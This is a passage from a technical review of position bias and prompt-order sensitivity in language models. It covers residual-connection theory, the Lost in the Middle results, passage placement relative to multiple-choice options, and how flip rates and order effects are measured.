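They also trained small attention-only networks to find the one item in a list of eight that matched a query. The matching item was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, so the training data did not favor any position. Deeper networks still favored earlier items more strongly than shallower ones did, with every encoding tested.

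### Residual connections and the U-shaped profile

Trained language models do not collapse onto their first token, even with dozens of layers. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute much of the discrepancy to residual connections, which the earlier theorem leaves out. In a real transformer, a layer adds the attention output to the token's existing representation and doesn't replace it. They model this as a mixture,

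R = (1 − λ)·I + λ·A,

where A holds the attention weights, I leaves every token as it was, and λ is the share that comes from attention. Setting λ = 1 gives Wu and colleagues' case. The table applies λ = 1/2 to the three-token example and lists how much the third token draws from the first, second and third tokens.

| Layers | Attention only (λ = 1) | Half attention, half residual (λ = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
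| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 10 | 99.8%, 0.2%, under 0.01% | 90%, 8%, 2% |

After two layers with residual connections, the profile is U-shaped, with the largest share on the last token, the next largest on the first and the smallest on the middle one. But after ten layers, the first token dominates again. A residual connection of fixed strength delays the collapse but does not prevent it.

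Herasimchyk and colleagues proved that in an infinitely deep network, influence collapses onto the first token if the sum of λ over all the layers is infinite, and every token keeps a share of itself if the sum is finite. For example, if λ is 1/2 in the first layer of the three-token model, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, the sum is 1, and the last token retains about 47% of itself however many layers follow. The proof still assumes bounded query and key weights. It also assumes that the value weights can amplify the representations only by a limited amount in total, and that any bias from position encodings stays within a fixed range. Real networks have finitely many layers, so the theorem doesn't determine which case applies to a particular model.

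Their results for finite depth are closer to practice. Adding masked layers shifts influence toward earlier tokens, while stronger residual connections and encodings that favor nearby text shift it toward later ones. These results assume that a later token gives any opening stretch of the text no more total weight than an earlier token does. Equal weighting satisfies this condition, as in the example, where the three tokens give the first token weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. In the models they tested, attention averaged over many texts broke the condition rarely and by tiny amounts. The shape of a profile depends on how strong the opposing effects are, so the results do not imply that every profile is U-shaped.

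To test the theory, they measured how strongly each token of a 256-token input affected the prediction of the next token, in ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They then calculated how far influence would have to move, on average, to turn the measured profile into the predicted one, as a fraction of the input's length. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, this distance averaged 0.62 for predictions based on attention alone, 0.60 with λ fixed at 1/2, and 0.09 with λ estimated separately for each layer.

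However, they estimated λ from trained models, so the close fit doesn't show that the architecture would produce the profile without training. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, avoids this problem by testing networks with random weights. Before training, queries and keys are unrelated, so each token gives roughly equal weight to everything it can draw on, as in the three-token example. In an untrained 24-layer network with the design of Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, the output was most sensitive to the first and last tokens of a 2,048-token input. Removing the rotary encoding barely changed this pattern.

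The most influential position had about 100 times the effect of the least influential one before training, and about 1,000 times afterwards. Chowdhury states that this sensitivity doesn't directly measure how well a model retrieves information, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to task performance for future work.

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, studied four trained models on windows of ten words. The importance of recent positions grew from layer to layer, while the importance of early positions was slight and faded. I don't think this contradicts the theory, which predicts that depth favors early tokens, because they measured which positions matter to the model's prediction at each layer rather than which words of the original input do. By the later layers, attention may already have copied information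 from early words into the last position.

### "Lost in the Middle" and later tests

A model could be less sensitive to the middle of its input and still answer every question correctly. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that position affects answers. The researchers tested models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question came with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the others were those a search system ranked as most relevant among the passages without it. The researchers moved the answer passage to different places in the list and checked whether the model's output contained a correct answer.

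With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, answered 75.8% of questions correctly when the answer passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no passages, it answered 56.1% correctly, slightly better than when the answer was in the middle of the list. Position mattered much less for Anthropic's Claude-1.3, whose accuracy ranged from 55.9% to 60.1%.

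A model could reasonably favor the first passage, since search engines list the best match first. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by shuffling the other passages and stating in the prompt that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the answer came first and rose slightly when it came in the middle or at the end, but the U shape remained. An expectation about ranking therefore explains at most a small part of the effect, unless the models did not use the statement.

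The weakness also appeared in a task that required no understanding of the text. The models received up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the identifier paired with a given key. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, but the accuracy of the longer-input version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% when the requested pair was in the worst position.

*HELMET* (2024) extended the analysis to inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with text near the end of the input. In long inputs, many did better with facts in the middle than with facts at the start, unlike the U-shaped pattern in earlier tests.

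In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) compared four more recent models. They inserted a paragraph of invented facts into text from Balzac's novels at ten depths and asked 30 questions about the facts. They repeated this at ten input lengths, up to the maximum each model accepted. Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2 found the facts almost perfectly at every depth, although Gemini's longest inputs had a million tokens. ChatGPT-5-mini's accuracy fell to about 80% when the facts were halfway through the input. Claude-4.5-haiku had the clearest U shape. On questions that required an inference from the facts, its accuracy fell to nearly 50% in the middle.

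These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2023. The newer test may be easier than its length suggests, because invented facts stand out in a novel more than one relevant passage does among 19 similar ones. All four models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Still, the flat results show that a long input doesn't have to produce a large position bias.

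### Bias from architecture and bias from training data

Chowdhury found position bias in untrained networks, which cannot have learned it from data, so some of the bias must come from the architecture. Comparisons with models that read their input without a causal mask also suggest this. Liu and colleagues tested Flan-UL2, which reads its input with attention in both directions. When the input was no longer than those seen in training, accuracy varied by only 1.9 percentage points with the position of the answer. On longer inputs, accuracy followed a U shape, higher when the answer was near the beginning or end than when it was in the middle.

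*Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) reports something similar for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which uses attention in both directions and fills in its reply over several passes, not strictly from left to right. It answered perfectly at every position up to 4,096 tokens, twice its training length. Beyond that, it favored text near the reply but not text at the beginning. If the causal mask produces the preference for early text, a model without the mask should lack that preference, as Dream-7B does. But both models differ from ordinary language models in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the mask's effect.

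Training data can also create a bias. Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on lists in which the matching item was always either first or last. With absolute or rotary encodings, the networks learned to favor both ends, and accuracy became U-shaped. Networks of the same design did not show the U shape when trained on lists with matches spread evenly throughout.

Networks with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favor only the first item. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence against Kazemnejad and colleagues' claim that the mask lets a network work out positions. They argue that such a network should also have learned the preference for the last item. I find this inconclusive because Kazemnejad and colleagues' proof uses a feed-forward layer directly after the first attention layer, while these networks had none until after the last attention layer.

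In full-sized language models, the two sources are harder to separate. Rahimi and colleagues found that position profiles hardly changed when they scrambled the words, with correlations above 0.99. This rules out the meaning of the particular text as the cause, but not a learned habit, which a trained model can also apply to scrambled text. Liu and colleagues tested whether the habit came from instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, because its examples often put the instruction first. MPT-30B showed a U shape before this stage, so tuning cannot have been the original cause in that model. The U shape remained after tuning, but tuning reduced the gap between the best and worst positions from nearly 10 points to around 4.

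More training on long texts can weaken the bias without changing the architecture. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) proposed that models neglect the middle because ordinary training rarely shows them that important information can be anywhere. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers depended on short segments scattered through long inputs, which greatly reduced the loss of information in the middle. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked the larger Hunyuan-A13B through additional training on long texts. At first, the model was worst at using facts 30% to 80% of the way through its input, but this weakness shrank substantially as training continued. The architecture can therefore initially bias a model toward the ends of its input, but how much this bias affects the answers depends on training.

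## Why text placed early cannot use text placed later

A model that reads from left to right builds its representation of each token from that token and the ones before it. The causal mask imposes this on a transformer, and the update rule imposes it on a recurrent model. If h(t) is the representation of token t in any layer, then

h(t) = f(x(1), …, x(t)).

Suppose a prompt contains the question "Which of them is older?" followed by a passage about two sisters. The word "them" would get the same representation if the passage were about two cathedrals. Later tokens can attend to that representation and combine it with the passage, but they can't change it. The first token of a prompt is the extreme case. *BOS Summary* (2026) notes that later tokens attend to it repeatedly even though its representation contains nothing about the rest of the prompt.

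The model can't use a document when it computes the representation of an earlier instruction, whether the instruction comes directly before the document or a thousand tokens earlier. This limit differs from position bias, which is about how much weight the model gives to text in a given place. It also differs from forgetting, because the early representation never contained the missing information.

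Position bias can occur even when early text can use later text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Dream and LLaDA, two diffusion language models without a causal mask, in *Where to Place the Query?*. They gave each model four worked examples and tried the question in every possible position among them. Accuracy was highest with the question last on school mathematics problems, and with the question first on Sudoku. Across five tasks, the standard deviation of accuracy between positions was 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points.

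The equation alone does not determine which order is better. If the question comes first, its tokens cannot use the passage, but the passage's tokens can use the question. If the passage comes first, the reverse is true.

### Moving the passage behind the options

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, compared two prompt orders on 21 decoder-only models (transformers with a causal mask) from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Every test item had a passage, a question about it and four answer options. One prompt gave the passage, then the question, then the options. The other gave the question and options first and the passage last. Both ended with a line asking for a letter, and the letter with the highest probability counted as the answer. Any consistent difference in answers between the two orders is unwarranted order dependence.

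Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last, a gap of 14.7 points. Every model did worse on average with the passage last. The gap was 6.2 points on LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, and 7.3 points on SciQ, a set of science questions. On RACE, which comes from English reading exams, it was 24.8 points for middle-school questions and 20.8 for high-school ones.

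Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *It Is Not About What You Say*, had found a similar effect on questions without answer options. Nine older models averaged 49.9% with the passage before the question and 36.4% with it after. In two of the 27 combinations of model and question set, scores were slightly higher with the passage after the question. Shaier and colleagues did not explain the effect, whereas Ok and Lee tested three explanations.

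### Unfamiliar formats and forgotten options

The first explanation is that models have seen more training prompts with the passage first. If instruction tuning had taught them this format, tuned models should have a larger gap than the base models they came from. In nine matched pairs, the average gap was 14.7 points for base models and 14.1 for tuned ones. Ok and Lee also added solved examples in the passage-last format to the prompt, but five examples raised accuracy in that format by only 3.1 points, to 57.6%.

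These tests rule out instruction tuning as the main cause, but not training data in general. Both models in a pair share their earlier training, which may have contained more text with the passage first. Also, five examples in a prompt can't replace training on a different format.

The models Ok and Lee tested could still repeat the options after reading the passage, which is evidence against the second explanation, that models forget the options as they read. When asked to repeat each option word for word, the models succeeded 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with it first.

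A model also sometimes responds to the wrong part of the prompt. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that when unrelated chat history followed the question, the model tended to answer the last message in that history. Ok and Lee's prompts make this less likely because they always end with a request for the answer.

### Models that read in both directions

The third explanation is the causal mask, which prevents each token from attending to later tokens. When the passage comes last, the options' representations depend only on the question and the options. If this causes the gap, models that read the whole prompt in both directions should not have one.

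Ok and Lee found almost no gap in BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which use attention in both directions, but these models scored between 21% and 24% in either order, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that can't do the task has little accuracy to lose, so this result is very weak evidence. Flan-T5, which processes the prompt in both directions and then generates its answer from left to right, is more informative. Its four sizes had an average gap of 2.3 points, and the largest answered 77.4% of questions correctly with the passage first.

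The table gives accuracy in percent for Flan-T5 and four other systems. Qwen3-Next is a hybrid of recurrence and attention that Ok and Lee tested only on LogiQA. The other rows are averages over all four question sets.

| Model | Passage first | Passage last | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 77.4 | 76.0 | not reported |
| Dream-7B, instruction-tuned | 79.6 | 78.1 | 61.5 |
| FalconMamba-7B, instruction-tuned | 74.0 | 55.2 | 57.1 |
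| Qwen3-Next-80B | 66.8 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 87.4 | 75.5 | 66.4 |

Dream is the strongest evidence for the third explanation. Its accuracy falls by 17 to 18 points without the passage, so it does use the passage, and it uses it almost equally well in either order. FalconMamba has no attention layers but processes text strictly from left to right, and its gap is larger than the transformers' average. This suggests that left-to-right processing in general causes the gap, and that the attention mask is one way of imposing it.

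These models also differ in their training. In *GLiDE*, Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the mask's effect. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen hybrid to choose among listed answers, once with the mask in its attention layers and once without it. Removing the mask raised accuracy from 87.0% to 88.4% and reduced the drop caused by changes in the input format from 1.25 points to 0.22. The accuracy gain may be small because the options came after the passage, so the model could already use the passage when processing them. The recurrent layers, three quarters of the total, still processed text from left to right. Each figure comes from a single training run.

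Removing the mask does not always help. *Project Ariadne* (2026), which describes a model that plans how to synthesize molecules, found no overall benefit from letting prompt tokens attend in both directions.

### Changing what the options can draw on

Ok and Lee then intervened on the options in the 21 decoder-only models. They first blocked attention from the option tokens to the passage in the passage-first prompt, and accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%.

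The second experiment ran each item in both orders and copied the options' internal states in the middle and later layers from the passage-first run into the passage-last run. This technique, called activation patching, raised passage-last accuracy by 6.0 points, although the effect on individual models ranged from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 16.6.

The third experiment changed only the prompt, by repeating the options after the passage. The second copy of the options can use everything before it, and accuracy rose by 8.2 points.

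The averages hide large differences between model families. The next table averages the published results for individual models, in percentage points.

| Family | Loss from putting the passage last | Loss from blocking attention | Change from patching | Gain from repeating options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (6 models) | 13.0 | 12.6 | −1.0 | 7.7 |
| Qwen (11 models) | 15.7 | 40.1 | +9.2 | 7.4 |
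| Gemma (4 models) | 14.4 | 11.5 | +7.5 | 11.2 |

For Llama and Gemma, blocking the options' attention to the passage hurt performance roughly as much as putting the passage last, as one would expect if most of the gap arises because the options can't use the passage. The evidence is inexact because the options could still get information about the passage indirectly through the question, which came after the passage and could draw on it.

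The block hurt the Qwen models far more than the options' lack of access to the passage can explain. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on SciQ fell from 97.8% to 24.5%, about the level of guessing. It scored 93% with the passage last, even though the options couldn't use the passage in that order either. The block must have disrupted something else in these models, so the overall loss of 26.8 points exaggerates the importance of the route from passage to options. The patching result supports the explanation for most Qwen and Gemma models, but four of the six Llama models got slightly or clearly worse.

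Repeating the options gave the most consistent result, with a gain for all 21 models. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, found that repeating the whole prompt helped seven commercial models more when the options came before the question than when they came after. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help, so the extra length alone does not explain the gain. But in Ok and Lee's experiment, repeating the options still left accuracy 6.5 points below the passage-first order. Part of this gap may be because they repeated only the options, so the question still could not use the passage.

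Written reasoning should also help, since the model generates it after reading the whole prompt. With step-by-step reasoning, the average gap between passage-first and passage-last accuracy in the 21 models shrank from 14.7 to 7.5 points. This is weaker support than it appears, because accuracy fell in both orders, from 69.3% to 58.1% with the passage first and from 54.5% to 50.6% with the passage last. Ok and Lee scored the reasoned answers differently, so they advise against directly comparing accuracy with and without reasoning.

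Gemini 3 Flash provides better evidence. With reasoning, its passage-last accuracy rose from 75.5% to 90.9%, and its gap shrank from 11.8 to 2.0 points.

### Why the final token does not close the gap

The model predicts its answer from the last token, which can draw on the question, the options and the passage whichever order they appear in. Ok and Lee respond that when the passage comes last, the model has to do all the matching in a single step, comparing four options with the evidence using option representations that were computed without that evidence. They acknowledge that an ideal model could still do this, so the zero mutual information does not by itself imply lower accuracy.

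Their own equation also permits more matching than this argument implies. The passage comes after the question and options, so its tokens can use information from both. If one option is "Lyon", the representation of a passage token in "the family moved to Lyon" could reflect the match. The closing line that asks for the answer is also several tokens long, and each of them can use information from the whole prompt.

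*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) offers a clue to why models don't do the matching there. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B as these models answered multiple-choice questions. At the line break after each option, a classifier could tell whether that option was correct. Right after the last option, before the prompt asked for an answer, another classifier could identify which option the model had chosen.

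The letter the models would output became readable only later. When Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but kept the options in place, the position of the selected option was still readable at the end of the list. The models therefore seem to select an option first and then retrieve its letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) likewise traces the prediction of the letter to attention in a few middle layers.

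If models evaluate options as they read them, a passage placed after the options comes too late to affect that first evaluation, which is based on how plausible each option looks given only the question. The final token can revise the evaluation, but the model may have had little training in doing so. This would explain why Ok and Lee found that accuracy was nearly the same with the passage last as with no passage.

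The evidence for this account is indirect, because Wong and colleagues' questions had no separate passage. The account also gives training a larger role than Ok and Lee do. The mask prevents options from using a later passage, but training determines whether the model learns to do the matching elsewhere.

Ok and Lee found that the gap also depended on where the correct answer appeared in the list. It was 22.4 points when the correct answer was option A and 9.9 points when it was option D. They suggest that the gap is smaller for D because D is closer to the passage. However, the passage comes after both options, so the model can't use it when processing either one, and this limit can't explain the difference between them. Position bias probably contributes to the overall gap as well.

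Models also make some use of a late passage in tasks without answer options. Ok and Lee gave ten of the models questions from SQuAD 2.0, where the answer is a phrase in a passage, and scored the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The average score was 61.2 with the passage before the question, 49.5 with it after and 17.3 with no passage. When they added four similar but irrelevant passages, as a search system might, the average was 39.9 with the passages before the question and 24.7 with them after.

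Theory offers only limited help in explaining why access to the full text is not enough. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves that a decoder-only transformer with L layers cannot solve a task with L lookups, each depending on the one before, if the model is small enough relative to its input. The proof relies on left-to-right processing. But it applies only when the number of attention heads, multiplied by their size and numerical precision, is at most n^(2^(−4L)) for an input of n tokens. For one layer and a million tokens, that maximum is about 2.4, far below any practical model. The theorem therefore shows that such limits exist but doesn't explain the measured gap.

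### When reading the question first should help

FalconMamba lost almost 19 points when the question came first, scoring slightly worse than it did with no passage. This is surprising because Arora and colleagues argue that a recurrent model that reads the question first needs to retain only one fact from the passage instead of every fact.

The memory argument applies when the state is too small to hold the passage. The state's size was probably not the main difficulty here, since FalconMamba answered 74% of questions correctly when the passage came before the question. With the question first, it had to keep the question and four options in its state while reading the passage, and recognize the relevant evidence as it appeared.

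On a simpler task, knowing the question early does help. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) gave 8-billion-parameter models a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one number. When the request came only after the list, the Mamba models began to make mistakes on inputs longer than about 500 tokens. They did better when the prompt also named the person before the list, but they were still less accurate than a transformer. Unlike Ok and Lee's prompts, this one also asked for the number after the list, so the model didn't have to remember the request.

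Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, investigated why the early request did not help more. They gave two Mamba-2 models the same kind of list, but added the word "target" before the requested entry. On long lists, this more than doubled one model's accuracy. Adding the word did not enlarge the state, so lack of memory cannot have been the only problem.

They traced the failure to the gates that control what enters the state. Each layer computes its gates from its own representation of the current token. In the early layers, the representation of a phone digit does not yet show that the digit belongs to the requested person. Without the marker, this information took nearly ten layers to become clearly readable and several more to reach the gates. By then, some of the layers that mattered most for storing the number had already updated their state.

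To test this, Yarden and colleagues copied the gate values for the number's ten digits from a run with the marker into a run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level of runs with the marker, and copying in the other direction lowered it. Increasing those gate values directly made retrieval nearly perfect. The researchers did not determine whether the delay comes from ordinary training, which mostly rewards local predictions, or from the design of the gates.

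A later token can access earlier text, but the model may not use that text in time. When it does, putting the query first can work better, even for a commercial language model. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), a test of finding passages in long transcripts, GPT-5 mini located 63.3% of the targets in the last third of the transcript when the query came first and 48.3% when it came last.

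## How order effects are measured, and how large they are

Published order effects range from zero to 91 percentage points. Differences between models and tasks account for some of that range, but much of it comes from what the researchers measured and which orders they tried.

### Four measures of an order effect

The flip rate over several orders is

F = (questions that receive at least two different answers) / (all questions).

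Suppose an experimenter asks a model 100 questions, then reorders the answer options and asks again, and 18 answers change. Sending the original prompt a second time changes 6 answers. The excess flip rate, the part that run-to-run variation doesn't explain, is 18 − 6 = 12 percentage points. This is an estimate, because chance and order can both change the same answer. If they act independently, order changes about 12.8% of answers, since 1 − 0.94 × 0.872 = 0.18. With only 100 questions, the margin of error is about 9 points, so the true excess could be anywhere from 3 to 21 points.

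The flip rate and the baseline must come from the same number of runs. Suppose a model gives one answer to a question in 90% of all possible orders and another answer in the remaining 10%. The answers from two randomly chosen orders will differ 18% of the time, while the answers from six will include at least one difference 47% of the time. Subtracting a two-run baseline from a six-order flip rate would therefore count variation that comes from asking more often as an effect of order. Paruchuri and colleagues avoid this by using six runs for both.

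Flip rates don't show whether accuracy rises or falls, so researchers compute the accuracy A(π) in each order π and report the spread, usually as a standard deviation. If a model scores 78%, 80% and 82% in three orders, the standard deviation is 2 points. The spread can be small even when many answers flip. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5 mini two equivalent versions of the same logic problems, the second reshuffled and reworded. Accuracy was 70% on one version and 72% on the other, but the model solved 33% of the problems in only one version.

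The best-worst gap is the highest accuracy minus the lowest,

G = max A(π) − min A(π),

or 4 points in the example with three orders. Trying another order can raise the maximum or lower the minimum, but it can't do the reverse, so the gap can only stay the same or grow. If accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected gap is 2.3 points with two orders, 6.2 with ten and 10.0 with 100. The gap grows in the same way when no order is really better than any other and all the variation is chance. A reader therefore needs to know how many orders the researchers tried and how many runs they made in each.

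### Flip rates and the noise baseline

Paruchuri and colleagues made the broadest measurements of recent models, testing 18 models that accept both text and images on 12 datasets, with six orders per item. The table gives flip rates in percent for five of the models and the average for all 18.

| Model | Answer options | Passages | Ranked documents | Images | Mixed text and images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
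| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 24 | 11 | 13 | 26 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9 | 23 | 26 | 15 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 27 | 34 | 29 | 26 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 79 | 72 | 41 | 35 | 84 |
| Average of 18 models | 36 | 41 | 26 | 24 | 50 |

More capable models flipped less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between ability and flip rate. The columns are not strictly comparable, because the researchers measured flips in different ways. For passages and ranked documents, they mostly compared short written answers, so two phrasings of the same answer could count as a flip. For mixed text and images, another language model judged whether longer answers agreed. On questions with short known answers, this judge produced flip rates 5 to 11 points higher than direct comparison with the correct answer.

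To estimate how much of these flip rates is run-to-run variation, Paruchuri and colleagues reran identical prompts on two Gemini models at temperature 0, which tells the software to pick the most probable token every time. Commercial services can still give different answers at this setting. On medical questions with retrieved passages, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 20% of items across six orders and on 11% across six identical runs, an excess of 9 percentage points. The excess was 6 points for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. On medical questions with several images, the excess was 7 points for Pro and 4 for Flash. Averaged over several datasets, it was about 5 points for answer options and passages and about 2 for ranked documents.

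At higher temperatures, the average excess fell to around 2 points or less. Order may matter just as much at these settings, but there is more random variation, so most of the unstable answers change even on an identical rerun.

The baseline for Gemini may not apply to other developers' models. OpenAI and Anthropic did not let the researchers set the temperature on their reasoning models. In a separate check with three identical calls, Claude Opus 4.7 gave differing answers in 6% of cases and ChatGPT 5.5 in 29%. ChatGPT 5.5's 29% is higher than its average flip rate of 19% across orders, although the two figures may come from different questions. However, when the researchers took a majority vote over three calls for each order, the flip rates of all six commercial models changed by at most 4 percentage points. A vote should remove much of the random variation, so order probably causes a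 good share of the flips in those models too.

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to this instability. Paruchuri and colleagues showed seven models medical evidence in stages and asked how confident they were. The models changed their answers 9 to 62 percentage points more often than their stated confidence implied, if 90% confidence is taken to mean that the answer will change about 10% of the time.

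### Answer options

In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) drew attention to this problem by showing that reordering the answer options substantially changed models' performance. Hanna and Feng (2026) recount this result in *A, B, C, or Stable?*.

Hanna and Feng tested four small models by rotating the options so that each appeared once in every position. On 1,140 exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, the flip rate was 20% for GPT-4.1 mini, 23% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 31% for Qwen2.5-7B and 55% for Llama-3.1-8B. All four were more accurate on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and their flip rates there were 6%, 8%, 14% and 30%, in the same order.

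Hanna and Feng also measured whether the models favored particular positions. They computed accuracy with the correct option in each position, then took the standard deviation across positions. Asking Llama to reason before answering reduced this standard deviation from 5.6 points to 0.8 on the exam questions, but reduced the flip rate only from 55% to 53%. Llama had largely stopped favoring certain positions without becoming much more consistent. This may be because its written reasoning varied between runs. Hanna and Feng did not repeat each rotation with the options in the same order, so they can't separate that variation from an effect of order. For GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning cut the flip rate from 20% to 13%.

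Some recent tests have found little effect beyond noise. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) found that reordering the options mostly changed scores about as much as rerunning the original order on different hardware. The largest exception was a 32-billion-parameter model that gained 9 points on jigsaw puzzles when the options appeared in reverse order. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) also reports mostly small order effects, but the effect was 23 points for GPT-5 mini on yes-or-no questions, so an average over models can obscure a large effect in one of them.

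### Worked examples

Developers often put a few solved examples in a prompt to show the model what to do. *Lost at the End* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces later work on order back to Lu and colleagues (2022), who found that reordering such examples could move accuracy from near chance to near the best results of the time.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters: Rethinking Prompt Construction in In-Context Learning*, compared the effects of reordering the examples in a prompt and replacing them. They tested 15 models on classification, mathematics and general knowledge, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Reordering a set gave an average standard deviation of 2.0 points in accuracy, and switching between sets gave 2.3. Both effects were fairly small, and the order of the examples mattered nearly as much as the choice of examples.

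The contrast with the 2022 result is partly due to measurement. Four examples can be arranged in 24 orders, and a standard deviation of 2 points across them implies a gap of about 8 points between the best and worst orders. That gap is still far smaller than a fall to near chance.

GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, was the only commercial model in the comparison. Its standard deviation was 2.3 points across orders and 2.0 across choices of examples. Two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning had the largest order effects, at 2.9 and 3.6 points, so training a model to reason does not guarantee stable results.

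Another experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues suggests that the spread is not all noise, although they did not rerun identical prompts. They tried 128 orders on 1,000 practice questions and chose the most accurate one. On separate test questions, that order did nearly as well as the best of the 128 and clearly better than the average. However, the best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than a random order on another set.

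Order effects also depend on the type of output. In tests by Paruchuri and colleagues, the order of solved examples hardly affected Gemini models' answers to school mathematics problems, but the models' flip rates on programming tasks were 32% to 54%. A programming problem has many correct solutions, so some of these flips may be between two working programs.

### Premises in a logical argument

The order of premises does not affect what logically follows from them. Xinyun Chen and colleagues nevertheless showed in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) that reordering premises affected models' deductive and mathematical reasoning, according to Tao's *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026). *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the premises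 reduced fallacies in most of the tested models, as it often does in people.

The better order varies by model. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on arguments that combine a general rule with a specific fact. In one type of argument, putting the specific fact first raised Code Llama 13B's accuracy from 0% to about 80% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's.

More recent models do better, at least on a simple task. Jiang and Zhai gave six models a shuffled list of statements describing a line of 4 to 1,024 people, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked whether one person was in front of another. Reshuffling the statements changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewording them as well, for instance to "Bob is behind Amy", lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9 points and GPT-5's by a further 11.

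The 1.4-point change in accuracy may understate the effect of order. Answers that reordering made wrong can be offset by answers it made right. The questions also concerned the two people at the ends of the line, and the person at the front never appears behind anyone, so a model can answer from a single statement without connecting the others. Reordering might do more harm to a proof that needs every step.

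On this task, GPT-5.4 gave matching answers to the original version and the reshuffled and reworded version in 79% of cases without reasoning and in 99% at high reasoning effort. In a harder test with 2,048 people, its accuracy at high effort was 94% on the original version and 65% on the reshuffled and reworded one. The rewording may account for much of that drop.

Reordering the input changes a model's internal state even when the answer stays the same. Tao gave 16 small models lists of numerical rules, such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, in 50 different orders and asked for G(F(3)). The more accurate models also had internal representations that distinguished the orders more clearly. This is only a correlation, and for the longest chains of rules it became inconclusive once Tao controlled for model size.

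### Retrieved and conflicting documents

Liu, Gu and colleagues tested models that answer questions about a picture using passages from Wikipedia. Each prompt contained one passage with the answer and the nine wrong passages that a search system had ranked as most relevant. Only the position of the answer passage changed between versions of a prompt. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 45% of questions correctly with that passage first, 32% with it in the middle and 29% with it last. Across three models of similar size and two question sets, accuracy was 16 to 26 points higher with the passage first than with it last. Moving the passage from the middle to the end did not raise accuracy in five of the six combinations of model and question set, whereas *Lost in the Middle* reported a U-shaped pattern.

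A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters, did better but still showed a 10.5-point difference between first and last. The image did not cause the effect, because the difference was at least as large in the three combinations repeated without it.

When documents conflict, their wording can matter more than their order. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave Gemma 4 e4b, a small open model from Google, two short texts that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall". Fitch swapped both the order of the texts and which word each one recommended. Averaging over the four combinations cancels out any bias the model has toward one of the words.

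In all ten versions of the prompt, moving a text from second place to first increased the odds that the model would choose its word, by a factor of 1.4 to 5.9 depending on how Fitch worded the headings and sentences. One version presented one text as an official guideline and the other as a recent team update. In that version, presenting a text as the update multiplied the odds of its word by about 8, while placing it first multiplied them by 1.7.

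The study covers one model, 13 pairs of words and very short prompts. Part of the variation between wordings may come from the design, because Fitch averaged over more arrangements for some wordings than for others. But the results show why a measurement from a single template may not hold for another prompt, even with the same model.

### Long lists of independent items

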